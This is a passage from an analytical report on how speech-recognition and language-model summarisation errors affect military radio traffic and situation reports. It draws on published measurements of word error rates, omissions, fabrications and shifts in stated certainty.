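The starting figures are probably too high. Whisper often writes "27" where a human transcriber writes "two seven", and the researchers don't mention making such spellings match before counting errors. They also ran large-v3 on ATCOSIM, a set of clean recordings from simulated air traffic control, and got a WER of 80.4%, which is hard to explain by mishearing alone.

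The 9.8% figure is more believable, since the training would also have taught the model how the transcribers write numbers. But it applies only to this kind of recording. The adapted model's WER was 51.1% on ATCOSIM, where the speakers have German, Swiss and French accents, and 57.4% on ATCO2, a collection of recordings from real airports. A force that bought this recogniser for its 9.8% WER and used it on an exercise with European allies could find half the words wrong.

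Launch control is another setting with trained speakers, dense jargon and serious consequences. In *Automatic speech recognition for launch control center communication using recurrent neural networks*, Yun, Osborne and colleagues (2018) tested four existing recognisers on NASA sentences and got WERs of 31% to 53%. Their own network, adapted to the task, reached 18%. Nine laboratory members read the sentences aloud for the test, so these were not live recordings. The researchers describe no separate set of test sentences, and the 18% may be too low if the network was trained on the sentences used to test it. The figures are dated by 2026 standards and are useful mainly for what they show about jargon.

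The most recent figure comes from *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), which used WhisperX, a system built on Whisper that adds the time of each word, to transcribe recordings from body-worn cameras. WhisperX made 157 errors in 484 words, a WER of 32.4%. The sample, perhaps three minutes of talk, is too small for a precise estimate, but it suggests that movement, background noise and overlapping speech still cause many errors.

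The police and air traffic figures all come from recognisers released before 2025. Newer ones may do better, but a good score on clean speech is weak evidence that they do. Srivastava and colleagues cite WERs for an earlier Whisper model, large-v2, of 2.7% on audiobook readings, 25.5% on a standard test of noisy speech and 36.4% on recordings of meetings. A headquarters will have to test a newer recogniser on recordings of its own net's traffic to find out how well it performs there.

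None of these tests used recordings from combat, and none measured the error rate for a soldier shouting a report into a tactical radio while weapons fire nearby, or for the grid references, call signs and uses of "not" in such a report. The casualty drills included gunfire but no radio link, while the radio recordings came from police and air traffic control and had no gunfire. Adding the error rates together would not give the rate for combat, because noise, radio distortion and unfamiliar vocabulary often contribute to an error in the same word.

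### What each cause costs

The cleanest measurements of how background noise affects transcription come from Richey, Barrios and colleagues (2018), in *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus*. They played audiobook recordings through a loudspeaker in two furnished rooms and re-recorded them with microphones placed around each room. The words and voices stayed the same, so any change in the WER came from the room and the noise. Their recogniser had a WER of 9.3% on the original recordings and 19.0% on the re-recordings without added noise. The WER rose to 27.6% with a television playing, 29.3% with music, and 33.0% with a babble of other voices.

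The type of noise mattered as well as its strength. The television lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the speech relative to the background, by only 1.4 decibels, but it added almost nine percentage points to the WER. One likely reason is that a recogniser can confuse speech from the television with the speaker's words. Background speech in a crowded command post creates the same problem, even when no engine is running. The recogniser dates from 2018, so the size of these effects has probably changed.

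The effect of engine and weapon noise is harder to isolate. In the casualty drills, training the model on battlefield noise cut the WER by 27 percentage points, which suggests that noise caused a large share of the original errors. But the developers did not run the same drills in quiet conditions, so nobody knows how many errors would have remained.

Removing noise before transcription increased errors in both studies that measured it. Adding a noise-removal program to the best version of the casualty software raised its WER from 33.3% to 46.3%. According to the developers, this happened because such programs strengthen the main speaker's voice and suppress everyone else's, including the patient's answers to the medic. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, noise removal also consistently increased errors, and evening out the loudness worked better. The developers still used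 the cleaned audio to work out who was speaking.

Srivastava and colleagues found only a weak link between a transmission's estimated audio quality and its WER on the Chicago recordings, and the link weakened further after they trained the recogniser on police radio. They concluded that noise removal was unlikely to help much on these recordings.

Narrow bandwidth and lost data affect analogue and digital radios differently. *RADE* passed 500 audiobook recordings through simulated long-range radio links and transcribed the results with Whisper. On analogue voice radio, limited to 300 to 2,700 hertz, errors increased gradually as the signal weakened. FreeDV 700D, a widely used digital system, broke down suddenly at a signal-to-noise ratio of about −2 decibels, where its error correction could no longer repair the damaged data. People listening to analogue radio can hear the hiss grow and ask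 for a repeat before they lose the words, but they may get much less warning on a digital link.

None of these studies isolates the effect of stress or raised voices. People who shout over an engine raise their pitch and lengthen their vowels, so they sound unlike most of the speech that recognisers are trained on. They may also talk faster, and Wee and colleagues list fast speech as one reason recognisers struggle with air traffic controllers. The medics in the casualty drills worked in loud noise, but without the stress of treating real casualties.

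Accents have a large effect on error rates even when the audio is clean. Srivastava and colleagues cite a WER of 19.7% for Whisper on clear speech in a range of English accents, compared with 2.7% on audiobooks. In air traffic control, Wee and colleagues cite a survey in which accuracy differed by up to 26 percentage points between accents. In their own tests, a version of Whisper large-v3 that another team had trained on the ATCO2 airport recordings had a WER of 37.6% on those recordings and 55.3% on the Singaporean ones. Some of this gap will come from local place names and phrases, which change along with the accent.

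Accents are a particular difficulty for coalitions, in which a Dutch, a German and a Canadian officer may all speak English on the same radio net. Training a system on another accent does not always solve the problem. Wee and colleagues report that when developers trained an Airbus system on Chinese-accented speech, it got worse at recognising accents it had already learned.

Two studies added specialist vocabulary as a separate step, which makes its effect easier to see. In the casualty drills, it cut the WER by about 10 percentage points, from 43.0% to 33.3%. For the NASA sentences, Yun and colleagues built a language model that included the engineers' abbreviations and technical terms, which cut the WER by 8 points, from 26% to 18%. Both gains came after the developers had already trained the recognisers to cope with noise.

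### How much adaptation recovers

The table shows what happened when developers adapted a recogniser to the speech it would have to transcribe. (The police figures differ slightly from those above because they come from another portion of the recordings, on which the researchers tested the same model before and after training.)

| Audio | Adaptation | WER before | WER after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
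| Casualty drills, 2021 | Battlefield noise, specialist vocabulary | 69.9% | 33.3% | 52% |
| Chicago police radio, 2024 | 33 hours of police recordings | 53.8% | 27.0% | 50% |
| Southeast Asian air traffic control, 2025 | 37 hours of local recordings | 122.6% | 9.8% | 92% |
| NASA sentences, 2018 | Altered copies of the recordings, specialist vocabulary | 48% | 18% | 63% |
| One man reading text, 2019 | 45 seconds of the speaker's voice | 7.4% | 5.4% | 28% |

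The way Whisper writes numbers almost certainly inflates the 92% reduction in errors for Singapore. Excluding that figure, adaptation to a noisy or specialised setting removed between half and two-thirds of the errors, so there seems little reason to use an unadapted recogniser on a military net. But even after adaptation, the casualty software had a WER of 33% and the police recogniser 27%.

Adaptation also requires correctly transcribed recordings. Krausman and colleagues cite an estimate that an hour of audio with a single speaker takes about four hours to type. At that rate, the 37 hours of Singaporean recordings would take around 150 hours to transcribe, and radio speech probably takes longer. On a military net, the typist would also need permission to hear the traffic. A unit that moves to a new region or joins a new coalition may have to repeat some of this work.

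Accurate transcription does not always require a large model. After training, Whisper Small did slightly better on the Singaporean recordings than a model more than three times its size, which had a WER of 11.8%. Wee and colleagues estimate that Whisper Small needs about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. It could therefore suit a vehicle or a small command post that has no connection to a large data centre.

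Software can also use information from outside the audio. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) describes a system that works out which aircraft a controller is addressing by combining the transcript with the positions of nearby aircraft. When the WER was above 60%, the position data kept call-sign recognition stable and added up to 15% to its accuracy. An army equivalent might compare a doubtful call sign with the list of stations on the net and their last known positions. It would help less with reports of enemy sightings, because the headquarters doesn't yet know the enemy's position.

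### How well people do

People also mishear radio speech. Srivastava and colleagues had several people transcribe the same Chicago police audio. The median difference from other people's transcripts, calculated like a WER, was 25.9% for professional transcribers and 28.9% for the rest. In interviews, many police officers asked to hear clips of police radio again because they couldn't understand them.

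The adapted recogniser's WER of 27.3% falls in the same range, but that does not mean it is as accurate as a person. If two people make different mistakes, their transcripts differ by more than either person's own error rate. Some of the differences were also only in spelling. The human error rate is therefore probably lower than 26%. However, the people worked through long recordings and could use the context, while the recogniser got one transmission at a time.

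Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*. They generated 60 recordings of a synthetic voice reading a New Jersey licence plate in the NATO phonetic alphabet ("alfa, bravo, charlie"). They encoded each recording with either P.25 Phase 2, a voice coder used in the digital radios of American emergency services, or AMR wideband, one used in mobile phones. They then damaged the encoded data with error bursts of different lengths.

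Twenty-nine people recruited online heard each recording once and typed in the plate. Google's recogniser and two sizes of Whisper did the same task, but the researchers' program helped them by replacing any word outside the phonetic alphabet with the alphabet word that looked most similar.

On undamaged P.25 audio, both versions of Whisper did slightly better than people, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Once the researchers damaged the data, people did better than every recogniser with both coders, and the gap grew as the bursts of damage got longer. Google's recogniser did worse than people in every condition. People also had difficulty with the damaged audio, and with the P.25 coder their accuracy fell at each increase in burst length.

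The experiment used a synthetic voice with no background noise, and the researchers did not adapt the recognisers. The software dated from around 2023, so a current recogniser might close some of the gap. But the human listeners were members of the public who heard each recording once and could not ask for a repeat. A trained radio operator who knows the unit's call signs and can ask for a repeat should do better.

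Training cannot always compensate for a bad radio channel. Janak and colleagues describe earlier tests of analogue and digital radios in the kind of noise firefighters work in. In some of those environments, listeners found none of the radios easy to understand.

### What a digit error rate means for a grid reference

Small error rates add up quickly when every digit has to be right. An eight-digit grid reference gives a position to within 10 metres. Suppose that the recogniser has a 5% chance of getting each digit wrong and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that all eight digits arrive intact is then

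0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

so about one grid reference in three contains at least one wrong digit. If the chance of error is 1% per digit, the result is 0.99^8, or about 92%, and roughly one reference in thirteen is wrong. For 99% of references to arrive intact, the recogniser could get only about one digit in 800 wrong.

A recogniser's overall WER is not a reliable substitute for its digit error rate in this calculation. Digits were among the words that off-the-shelf recognisers most often got wrong on the Chicago police recordings, so their error rate may be higher than the overall WER. Adapting a recogniser can also raise or lower its digit error rate.

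Real errors are not independent, either. A burst of interference can ruin several digits in a row, and a weak signal or an unfamiliar accent can affect a whole message. In the same 2024 study of call signs, a recogniser had an average WER of 26.8% on live air traffic recordings. The WER was 40% or more for 24% of the transcripts and above 60% for 9%, so many of the others must have been better than the average.

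Clustering changes how many grid references arrive intact. In the extreme case, a 5% digit error rate could mean that one message in twenty is nonsense and the other nineteen are perfect, so 95% of references would arrive intact instead of the 66% expected if errors were independent. An operator would also find the errors easier to notice, since eight garbled digits are more likely to look wrong than a single changed one. A single wrong digit can move the position by 10 metres or by several kilometres, depending on its place in the reference.

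## How automatic summaries omit, invent and distort

A day's transcribed reports are too long for a commander to read. When a language model summarizes them, it adds its own errors to any made in transcription.

### From a stack of reports to a paragraph

A program that summarises a batch of reports has to choose which ones to use, fit them into the model's input and have the model write the summary. If the batch is large, the program may also have to summarise its own summaries.

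To choose reports, the program often turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the user's request, and keeps the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. Suppose a watch officer asks for "enemy activity near the crossing". A patrol's report of trucks at the crossing will match well. An engineer's report that the bridge there has a cracked pier mentions no enemy, so the program may not select it, and then no model, however good, can include it in the summary.

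A model can fail to use a document it was given. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who examined answers about scientific papers found that models sometimes ignored one or more papers entirely or left required events out of a timeline.

A model can accept only a limited amount of text at once. Some programs cut off the excess, and the reader of the summary gets no sign that anything is missing. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, used language models to grade situation reports about natural disasters. The grading program cut each report after 20,000 characters, and 56 of the 100 professional reports on the three main disasters were longer than that. When Kumar had twelve of the longer reports regraded in full, their average completeness score rose by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1.

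Other programs split the batch into parts, summarise each part, and then summarise the summaries. One part may contain the body of a report without the heading that gives its time and position. The second round uses only the first summaries, so it cannot restore anything missing from them.

A model tends to write what usually appears in the kind of document it is producing. Situation reports usually assess what the enemy will do next, so a model may supply an assessment even if none of the source reports contains one. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on summaries of several documents and found that fabrications were more likely towards the end of a summary. When asked to summarise a topic that the documents did not cover, GPT-3.5-turbo still wrote a summary about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o 44% of the time. Both models are old by 2026 standards,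 but staffs routinely make such requests, for example by asking for a summary of enemy air activity on a day when there was none.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose a battalion receives three reports in one morning. At 0615, the patrol from the earlier example reports two trucks north of the crossing, one possibly carrying fuel. At 0640, an observation post reports four armed men on foot at the mill, heading east. At 0910, engineers report that the bridge will not support tanks. The table shows how a summary written at 1800 could go wrong.

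| Error | Line in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | (Nothing about the bridge) | The commander may send tanks across it |
| Fabrication | "A second convoy is expected tonight." | No report mentions a second convoy |
| Merging | "Four armed men with two trucks are north of the crossing." | The men and the trucks were in different places |
| Lost time or place | "Armed men are at the mill." | The sighting is eleven hours old, and the men were leaving |
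| Lost uncertainty | "One truck is carrying fuel." | The patrol said "possibly" |

Omissions mostly come from the first two steps, choosing and fitting, though a model can also leave out a report it received in full. Fabrications come from the writing step, and they often supply what that type of document normally contains. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three commercial products that draft medical notes from recorded consultations. Two of them described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations. The software had rewritten the patient's account of past symptoms as a doctor's examination findings, because medical notes normally have a section for such findings.

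Merging is hard to detect because every detail in the merged sentence comes from a real report. A checker who looks up "four armed men" and "two trucks" separately will find both in the source reports. The risk is highest when a batch contains several similar reports, which is normal for a headquarters whose companies all use the same format.

A report's time and position usually appear at the top and apply to everything below. When a model moves one sentence into a summary, it has to repeat both, or the reader will assume the sentence describes the present.

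### "Possibly" and the rules for intelligence writing

US intelligence agencies have rules about stating uncertainty because human analysts also handled it badly. The flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used terms of confidence without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004, Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive turned this requirement into rules for analysts.

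The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts who state how likely something is must use one of two sets of terms, with each term tied to a range of probabilities.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
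| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The table does not include "possibly", "may" or "could". If a model rewrites the patrol's "possibly carrying fuel" as "likely carrying fuel", it adds a probability of at least 55% that the patrol never gave. Replacing "likely" with "very likely", or the reverse, also moves the claim into a different probability range, even though the two terms are close in everyday English.

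The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, meaning how good the analyst thinks the evidence is. An analyst might consider an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that judgment because there are few sources. The directive forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers confuse them. A model condensing two pages into two sentences could easily combine them. It could also blur the required distinction between information, such as "two trucks halted north of the crossing", and a judgment about it, such as "enemy resupply".

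ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The note should cite the most original suitable source, so a brigade summary should cite the patrol's report instead of the battalion's summary of it. Analysts must also describe the source when its quality bears on a judgment, or when the information is much older than the product. The rule about age would apply to the eleven-hour-old sighting at the mill. If analysts substantially change a description that came with an intelligence source, they have to say so and explain why. A model that shortens "an untested source" to "a source" makes such a change without flagging it.

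These rules offer a good specification for a summariser, but they would not cover most of what a battalion writes, because Directive 206 applies only to designated types of analytic product. It also allows analysts to issue a product without full sourcing in a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. A commander may therefore have acted on the unsourced version long before the sourced one arrives.

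Analysts do not always follow the rules either. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the framework in Directive 203. Even if a summary keeps the analyst's exact word, the reader may still misunderstand it. In an older survey described by the CIA, policy offices consistently attached lower probabilities to expressions of likelihood than intelligence analysts did.

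### Checking what a summary contains

A summary is faithful if the sources support everything in it, which people can check one sentence at a time. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check medical notes that GPT-4 had written from consultation transcripts. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

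This is slow, and people can miss small errors when they judge longer passages. *Averaging Bias* (2026) found that human ratings of faithfulness do not reliably reflect errors in particular places. In one summary flagged by its manual review, the model had credited research on Andalusian Spanish to a named scholar whom the source never mentions. An otherwise accurate summary can make such a detail look credible, and in an intelligence report the detail might be the name of a unit.

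Automatic checkers are faster. The oldest count how many words a summary shares with one written by a person (ROUGE is the best known) or compare the two texts' meanings numerically (BERTScore). Both measure similarity, so their scores, like the word error rate, barely change when a summary drops a "not". Later checkers estimate whether the source text supports each claim. Some split the summary into single facts and check each one, and others use a second language model to judge the summary.

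Most of these checkers produce a single score. *CHI* (2026) points out that a summary with three wrong names gets the same score as one with three wrong numbers. These are different problems for a headquarters, because a wrong number may be a grid reference.

### Why omissions are harder to score

Omissions leave no wrong sentence to question, and they are also hard to score because every summary has to leave out most of its source. A scorer first has to decide which missing facts matter, and that depends on the reader. A summary that omits a bridge's weight limit could be dangerous for a commander with tanks but complete enough for one whose troops will cross on foot.

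Judgments of importance vary a lot when nobody has defined what counts as important. Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same medical details. The models' agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written criteria, two models reached 0.66, although that test used a different pair and more details. A headquarters could write such criteria too. Many commanders already give their staff a list of the information they most need, and scorers could grade summaries against it.

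Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, tried to learn importance from past practice. They used records of 5,000 hospital stays, with about 2.9 million sentences, and trained a program to predict which sentences a doctor's own summary would reflect. For a new stay, the program ranks the sentences by predicted importance, and a language model checks the top 100 against the machine-written summary:

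possible omissions = 100 most important source sentences ∩ sentences the summary does not cover

An army with years of situation reports could train a program in the same way. But the program would learn what staffs usually included, along with any bad habits. If battalions had always left out "no weapons seen", it would rank that phrase as unimportant.

Language models are poor at finding omissions without such help. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes, each with one correct note and one with a single planted error, and asked models in eight ways to score the notes. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so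 this weakness may be specific to machines.

Rewording the question or taking several votes did not solve the problem. The model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. The better of two versions of this method flagged 37% of notes with omissions and 6% of notes without any. Neither version could find a fact that was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note.

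*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes a different way to detect omissions, without searching the summary. The method changes one fact in the source, for instance from "bridge closed to tanks" to "bridge open to tanks", and measures how much this lowers the probability the model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should change noticeably if the summary contains the fact and barely change if it doesn't. Someone still has to choose which facts to test.

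### Measured rates of omission and fabrication

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with different instructions to the model, each on 25 consultations, which gave them 450 notes. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a fabrication. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%).

The two percentages have different denominators, so counting errors per note is clearer. The average note had 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions. Omissions were so much more common that they accounted for most of the major errors, with 286 major omissions and 84 major fabrications. The researchers stress that fabrications were more often major, at 44% compared with 17% of omissions.

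A rate of 1.47% also sounds lower than it is. The average note had about 29 sentences, and if errors were independent of each other, the chance of at least one fabrication in a note would be

1 − 0.9853^29 ≈ 0.35

or about one note in three. The true share is probably lower, since some notes will have had several. Of the 191 fabrications, 56 reversed something said in the consultation, such as by adding or removing a "not", and 33 mixed up unrelated topics, which is the nearest equivalent to merging two reports.

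The study used mock consultations and a 2023 version of GPT-4, and all the researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of software. Omissions were also the more common problem in later studies of other systems. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 machine-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 fabrications. In the test of three commercial products that Fox and colleagues describe, 31% of 565 notes had at least one confirmed failure. The largest group of failures concerned allergies and medication, which the notes left out or got wrong.

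The number of omissions reviewers find depends heavily on how they look. They found about 0.3 per summary in the 147 chart summaries. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, then used a program to pick the ten most likely omissions from each summary and showed them to two doctors. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten. A hospital stay produces far more text than most records, and requiring only one doctor to confirm an omission is a lenient standard, but part of the difference must come from pointing reviewers to specific sentences. A headquarters that relies on readers to report omissions will probably undercount them badly.

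Most tests on general text count only fabrications. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting fabrications, had models summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and technology. It used its own program to check each summary for unsupported content. In results from late 2025, the program flagged 13.6% of summaries by Gemini 3 Pro and over 10% of those by each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

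These rates are not directly comparable with the 1.47% from the medical notes, because Vectara counted whole summaries and Asgari and colleagues counted sentences. The rates also depend on the checker. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes an automatic judge that uses examples of errors marked by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that this judge found fabrications in 6% to 21% of selected models' outputs on a mix of summaries and other tasks.

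### How often models change the strength of a claim

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often rewriting changes the certainty of a statement. Five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. The researchers compared this model's judgments with those of 129 people. The people agreed only weakly with each other, but the model matched their average view better than a typical individual did.

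Radiology reports are the closer parallel to military reporting because they describe what somebody observed in a particular case, often in hedged language. When the models paraphrased one sentence from such a report, they changed its certainty in 24% to 38% of cases. Four of the five models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it. For whole reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences, though the researchers had done less to validate that measurement.

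Repeated rewriting made the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a radiology sentence once, the result was more certain than the original in 20% of cases. After five rounds, each starting from the previous version, the figure was 40%. A patrol's report that passes through company, battalion, brigade and division is rewritten four times. The model did not have to shorten the text in this experiment, and shortening makes it more likely that words like "possibly" are dropped.

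Models also broaden claims. A finding about one group of patients becomes a statement about patients in general, just as "two trucks without an escort on Tuesday" might become "enemy convoys move without escorts". Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analysed almost 5,000 summaries that ten models produced from scientific journal abstracts and articles, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

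Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human writers and found that the models' odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times as high. Press reports such as Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* described the models as five times more likely to overgeneralise, which exaggerates the difference if overgeneralising is common. If human writers overgeneralised in 20% of summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 55%, less than three times as often. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* notes that the study focused largely on medical research and that experts wrote the human summaries.

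Live Science reports that models were twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it asked for a simple summary. Asgari and colleagues reduced errors by changing the prompt, and their most useful changes were specific instructions. An early version told the model that every decision was "life or death and must be 100% accurate". A later one dropped that line and told the model, among other things, to include all important negations and preserve quantities. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across the 25 notes, and major fabrications from 4 to 1.

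Specific instructions have limits too. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of paraphrased scientific sentences whose certainty changed fell only from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average bias largely disappeared.

### Situation reports and intelligence

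No published study measures how often language models make errors when they summarise real military reports. The closest is Kumar's study of humanitarian situation reports, which resemble military reports in purpose and format. Kumar compared 121 reports by organisations such as the United Nations with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from social media posts about the same five disasters. Kumar judged completeness against a list of 15 topics, such as casualties, access and food.

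The best set of machine reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, scored 0.827 for completeness, and the professional reports scored 0.821. This difference could be due to chance, and three other models used as graders scored the professional reports higher. The machine reports still covered nearly as many topics as the professional ones.

Their contents were much weaker. For the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. The models invented few numbers. Kumar checked 25 of the machine reports' figures by hand, and 24 came from the posts. Most of the official figures never appeared in the posts, so no model could have found them. The machine reports were also less likely to give their own date, number and issuing organisation, for every disaster and every grader. A commander needs those details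 to tell whether a report is current and who is responsible for it.

Kumar also tested whether common automatic measures could be used to identify complete reports. ROUGE scores had no clear relation to completeness, and reports with higher BERTScores tended to be less complete, partly because they were shorter. An army that chose a summariser by its BERTScore could therefore get less complete reports.

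This study also had weaknesses. The same person approved the list of topics and then checked the graders, and the models worked from at most 400 posts a day. A headquarters would give its model actual reports, which should contain most of the figures needed.

Evidence from military and intelligence text is mostly informal. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a handbook and a mission report, among other tasks. They thought it did well but did not count its errors, and they worried that its answers changed between conversations for no apparent reason. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI and publicly available intelligence, describes a test in which models produced structured drafts but none wrote an acceptable report on who was behind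 a complex cyberattack. The review found no study of whether analysts' customers make better decisions with such tools.

### Will better models solve this?

Models have improved, and fabrications seem to have fallen the most. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which BART, a much smaller language model, made 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per medical note. They found that GPT-4 averaged 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions. The two teams may have counted differently, but on these figures fabrications fell by about 90% and omissions by less than half.

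By carefully revising the model's instructions, Asgari and colleagues cut major omissions from 61 in an earlier version to none in one experiment. They used the same consultations to revise the instructions and to measure the results, so the score on new ones might be worse. Some changes made the notes worse. When they had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major fabrications rose from 4 to 25. A list of facts had helped Fox and colleagues, but they used it to check a finished note rather than to write one.

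Vectara's results show that more capable models are not always more faithful to the source. One possible reason is that models trained to reason draw inferences from the text, even though Vectara's instructions forbade this. A staff officer might welcome an inference that two sightings are connected, but only if the summary labels it as an inference.

Progress on preserving uncertainty is less evident. Belem and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same companies. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. When paraphrasing radiology reports, the two were almost equal, at 27% and 29%. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini (19% and 11%). Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. Models released since both studies may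 do better, particularly if developers start training them to preserve uncertainty.

Nobody has published a trend for merged reports or lost times, because most tests combine them with other errors or don't count them. Even a perfect model would omit some important facts. If the search step leaves out the engineers' report, or nobody enters into the software that the commander has tanks, the model has no basis for treating the bridge as important.

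Human summarisers also make all five kinds of error. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, and these notes contained slightly more fabrications than the model's but fewer omissions. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note, averaging about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy, but the clinicians had also recorded "I think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. The audit used a stricter standard than doctors normally follow, so some of the omissions were probably deliberate.

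People seem to preserve a source's certainty better than models do. Belem and colleagues applied their measure to news stories that journalists had written about the same scientific findings, and 24% of the stories changed the certainty, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' versions. The journalists had more freedom and more background information than the models, so this was not a controlled comparison. In medical notes, a good model with well-tested instructions may already match a clinician on fabrications and omissions. Nobody has published the same comparison for a military staff, whose writers work through the night from dozens of reports to meet a fixed briefing time.

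## How one error travels from a source to an operation

Error rates for transcription and summarising are published separately, but a headquarters runs the two in sequence. Each later stage rewords the earlier mistakes along with the rest of the text, so a mistake that looked odd in the transcript can look ordinary in the briefing.

### When a summary tidies up a bad transcript

Errors in a machine transcript are often easy to spot. Suppose a patrol reports "four vehicles moving east" and the recogniser writes "for vehicles moving east", one of the most common mistakes on the Chicago police recordings. An operator who reads this will suspect a missing number, and can replay the audio or call the patrol. A language model that summarises the same line may write "Vehicles are moving east." That sentence is true and grammatical, so a reader would not guess that the patrol had counted the vehicles.

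The model might restore "four" instead, since that is the most likely reading. But correct and incorrect repairs both read as fluent English, so the reader of a summary can't tell which lines the model guessed.

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) gives some idea of how many errors a summary could hide in this way. The study examined cases in which a recogniser had substituted one word for another. Most substitutions changed the meaning, though the change did not always matter. Just over a quarter of all substitutions changed the meaning but made sense and were a plausible reading of what the speaker had said, so even a careful reader of the transcript would have little reason to question them. The other substitutions that changed the meaning, a group of roughly the same size or larger, did not make sense or were not a plausible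 reading. A reader had some chance of noticing these, but that chance may be gone once a model has rewritten the line.

Having a language model correct the transcript first can add errors. *Exploring the Integration of Large Language Models into Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on correcting machine transcripts, and the corrected versions generally contained more errors than the originals, even when the researchers kept the best of up to five attempts at each sentence. Current models would probably do better, but no model that works only from text can hear whether the speaker said "five" or "nine".

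The nearest published parallel to Primer's processing of Russian radio is *Cross-Lingual Conversational Speech Summarization with Large Language Models* (2024). The researchers used software to transcribe Spanish telephone conversations and translate them into English, then had several language models summarise the translations. They compared these summaries with those the same models wrote from accurate translations. Transcription and translation errors lowered the summaries' scores by no more than 10% in relative terms, less than the researchers had expected.

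The score offers limited reassurance because it was ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap measure ROUGE, which one wrong name or number barely changes. The researchers' examples include summaries with mistakes that they traced to the transcription or translation. A summary can evidently keep the gist of a poor transcript but get details wrong that a commander would act on.

Whether speech recognition or summarising introduces more errors depends on the audio. *Hierarchical Summarization for Longform Spoken Dialog* (2021) reports that Google's recogniser made very few errors on recorded discussions, while all three summarising models tested made frequent and substantial ones. It still warns that the few recognition errors would carry through to later stages. *Minuteman* (2023), which describes a tool that drafts minutes of meetings, traces most of the tool's errors to the recogniser, especially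 in names. For example, a server called Kea became "care" in the transcript. The speakers were often not native speakers of English, their microphones were poor and their vocabulary was technical.

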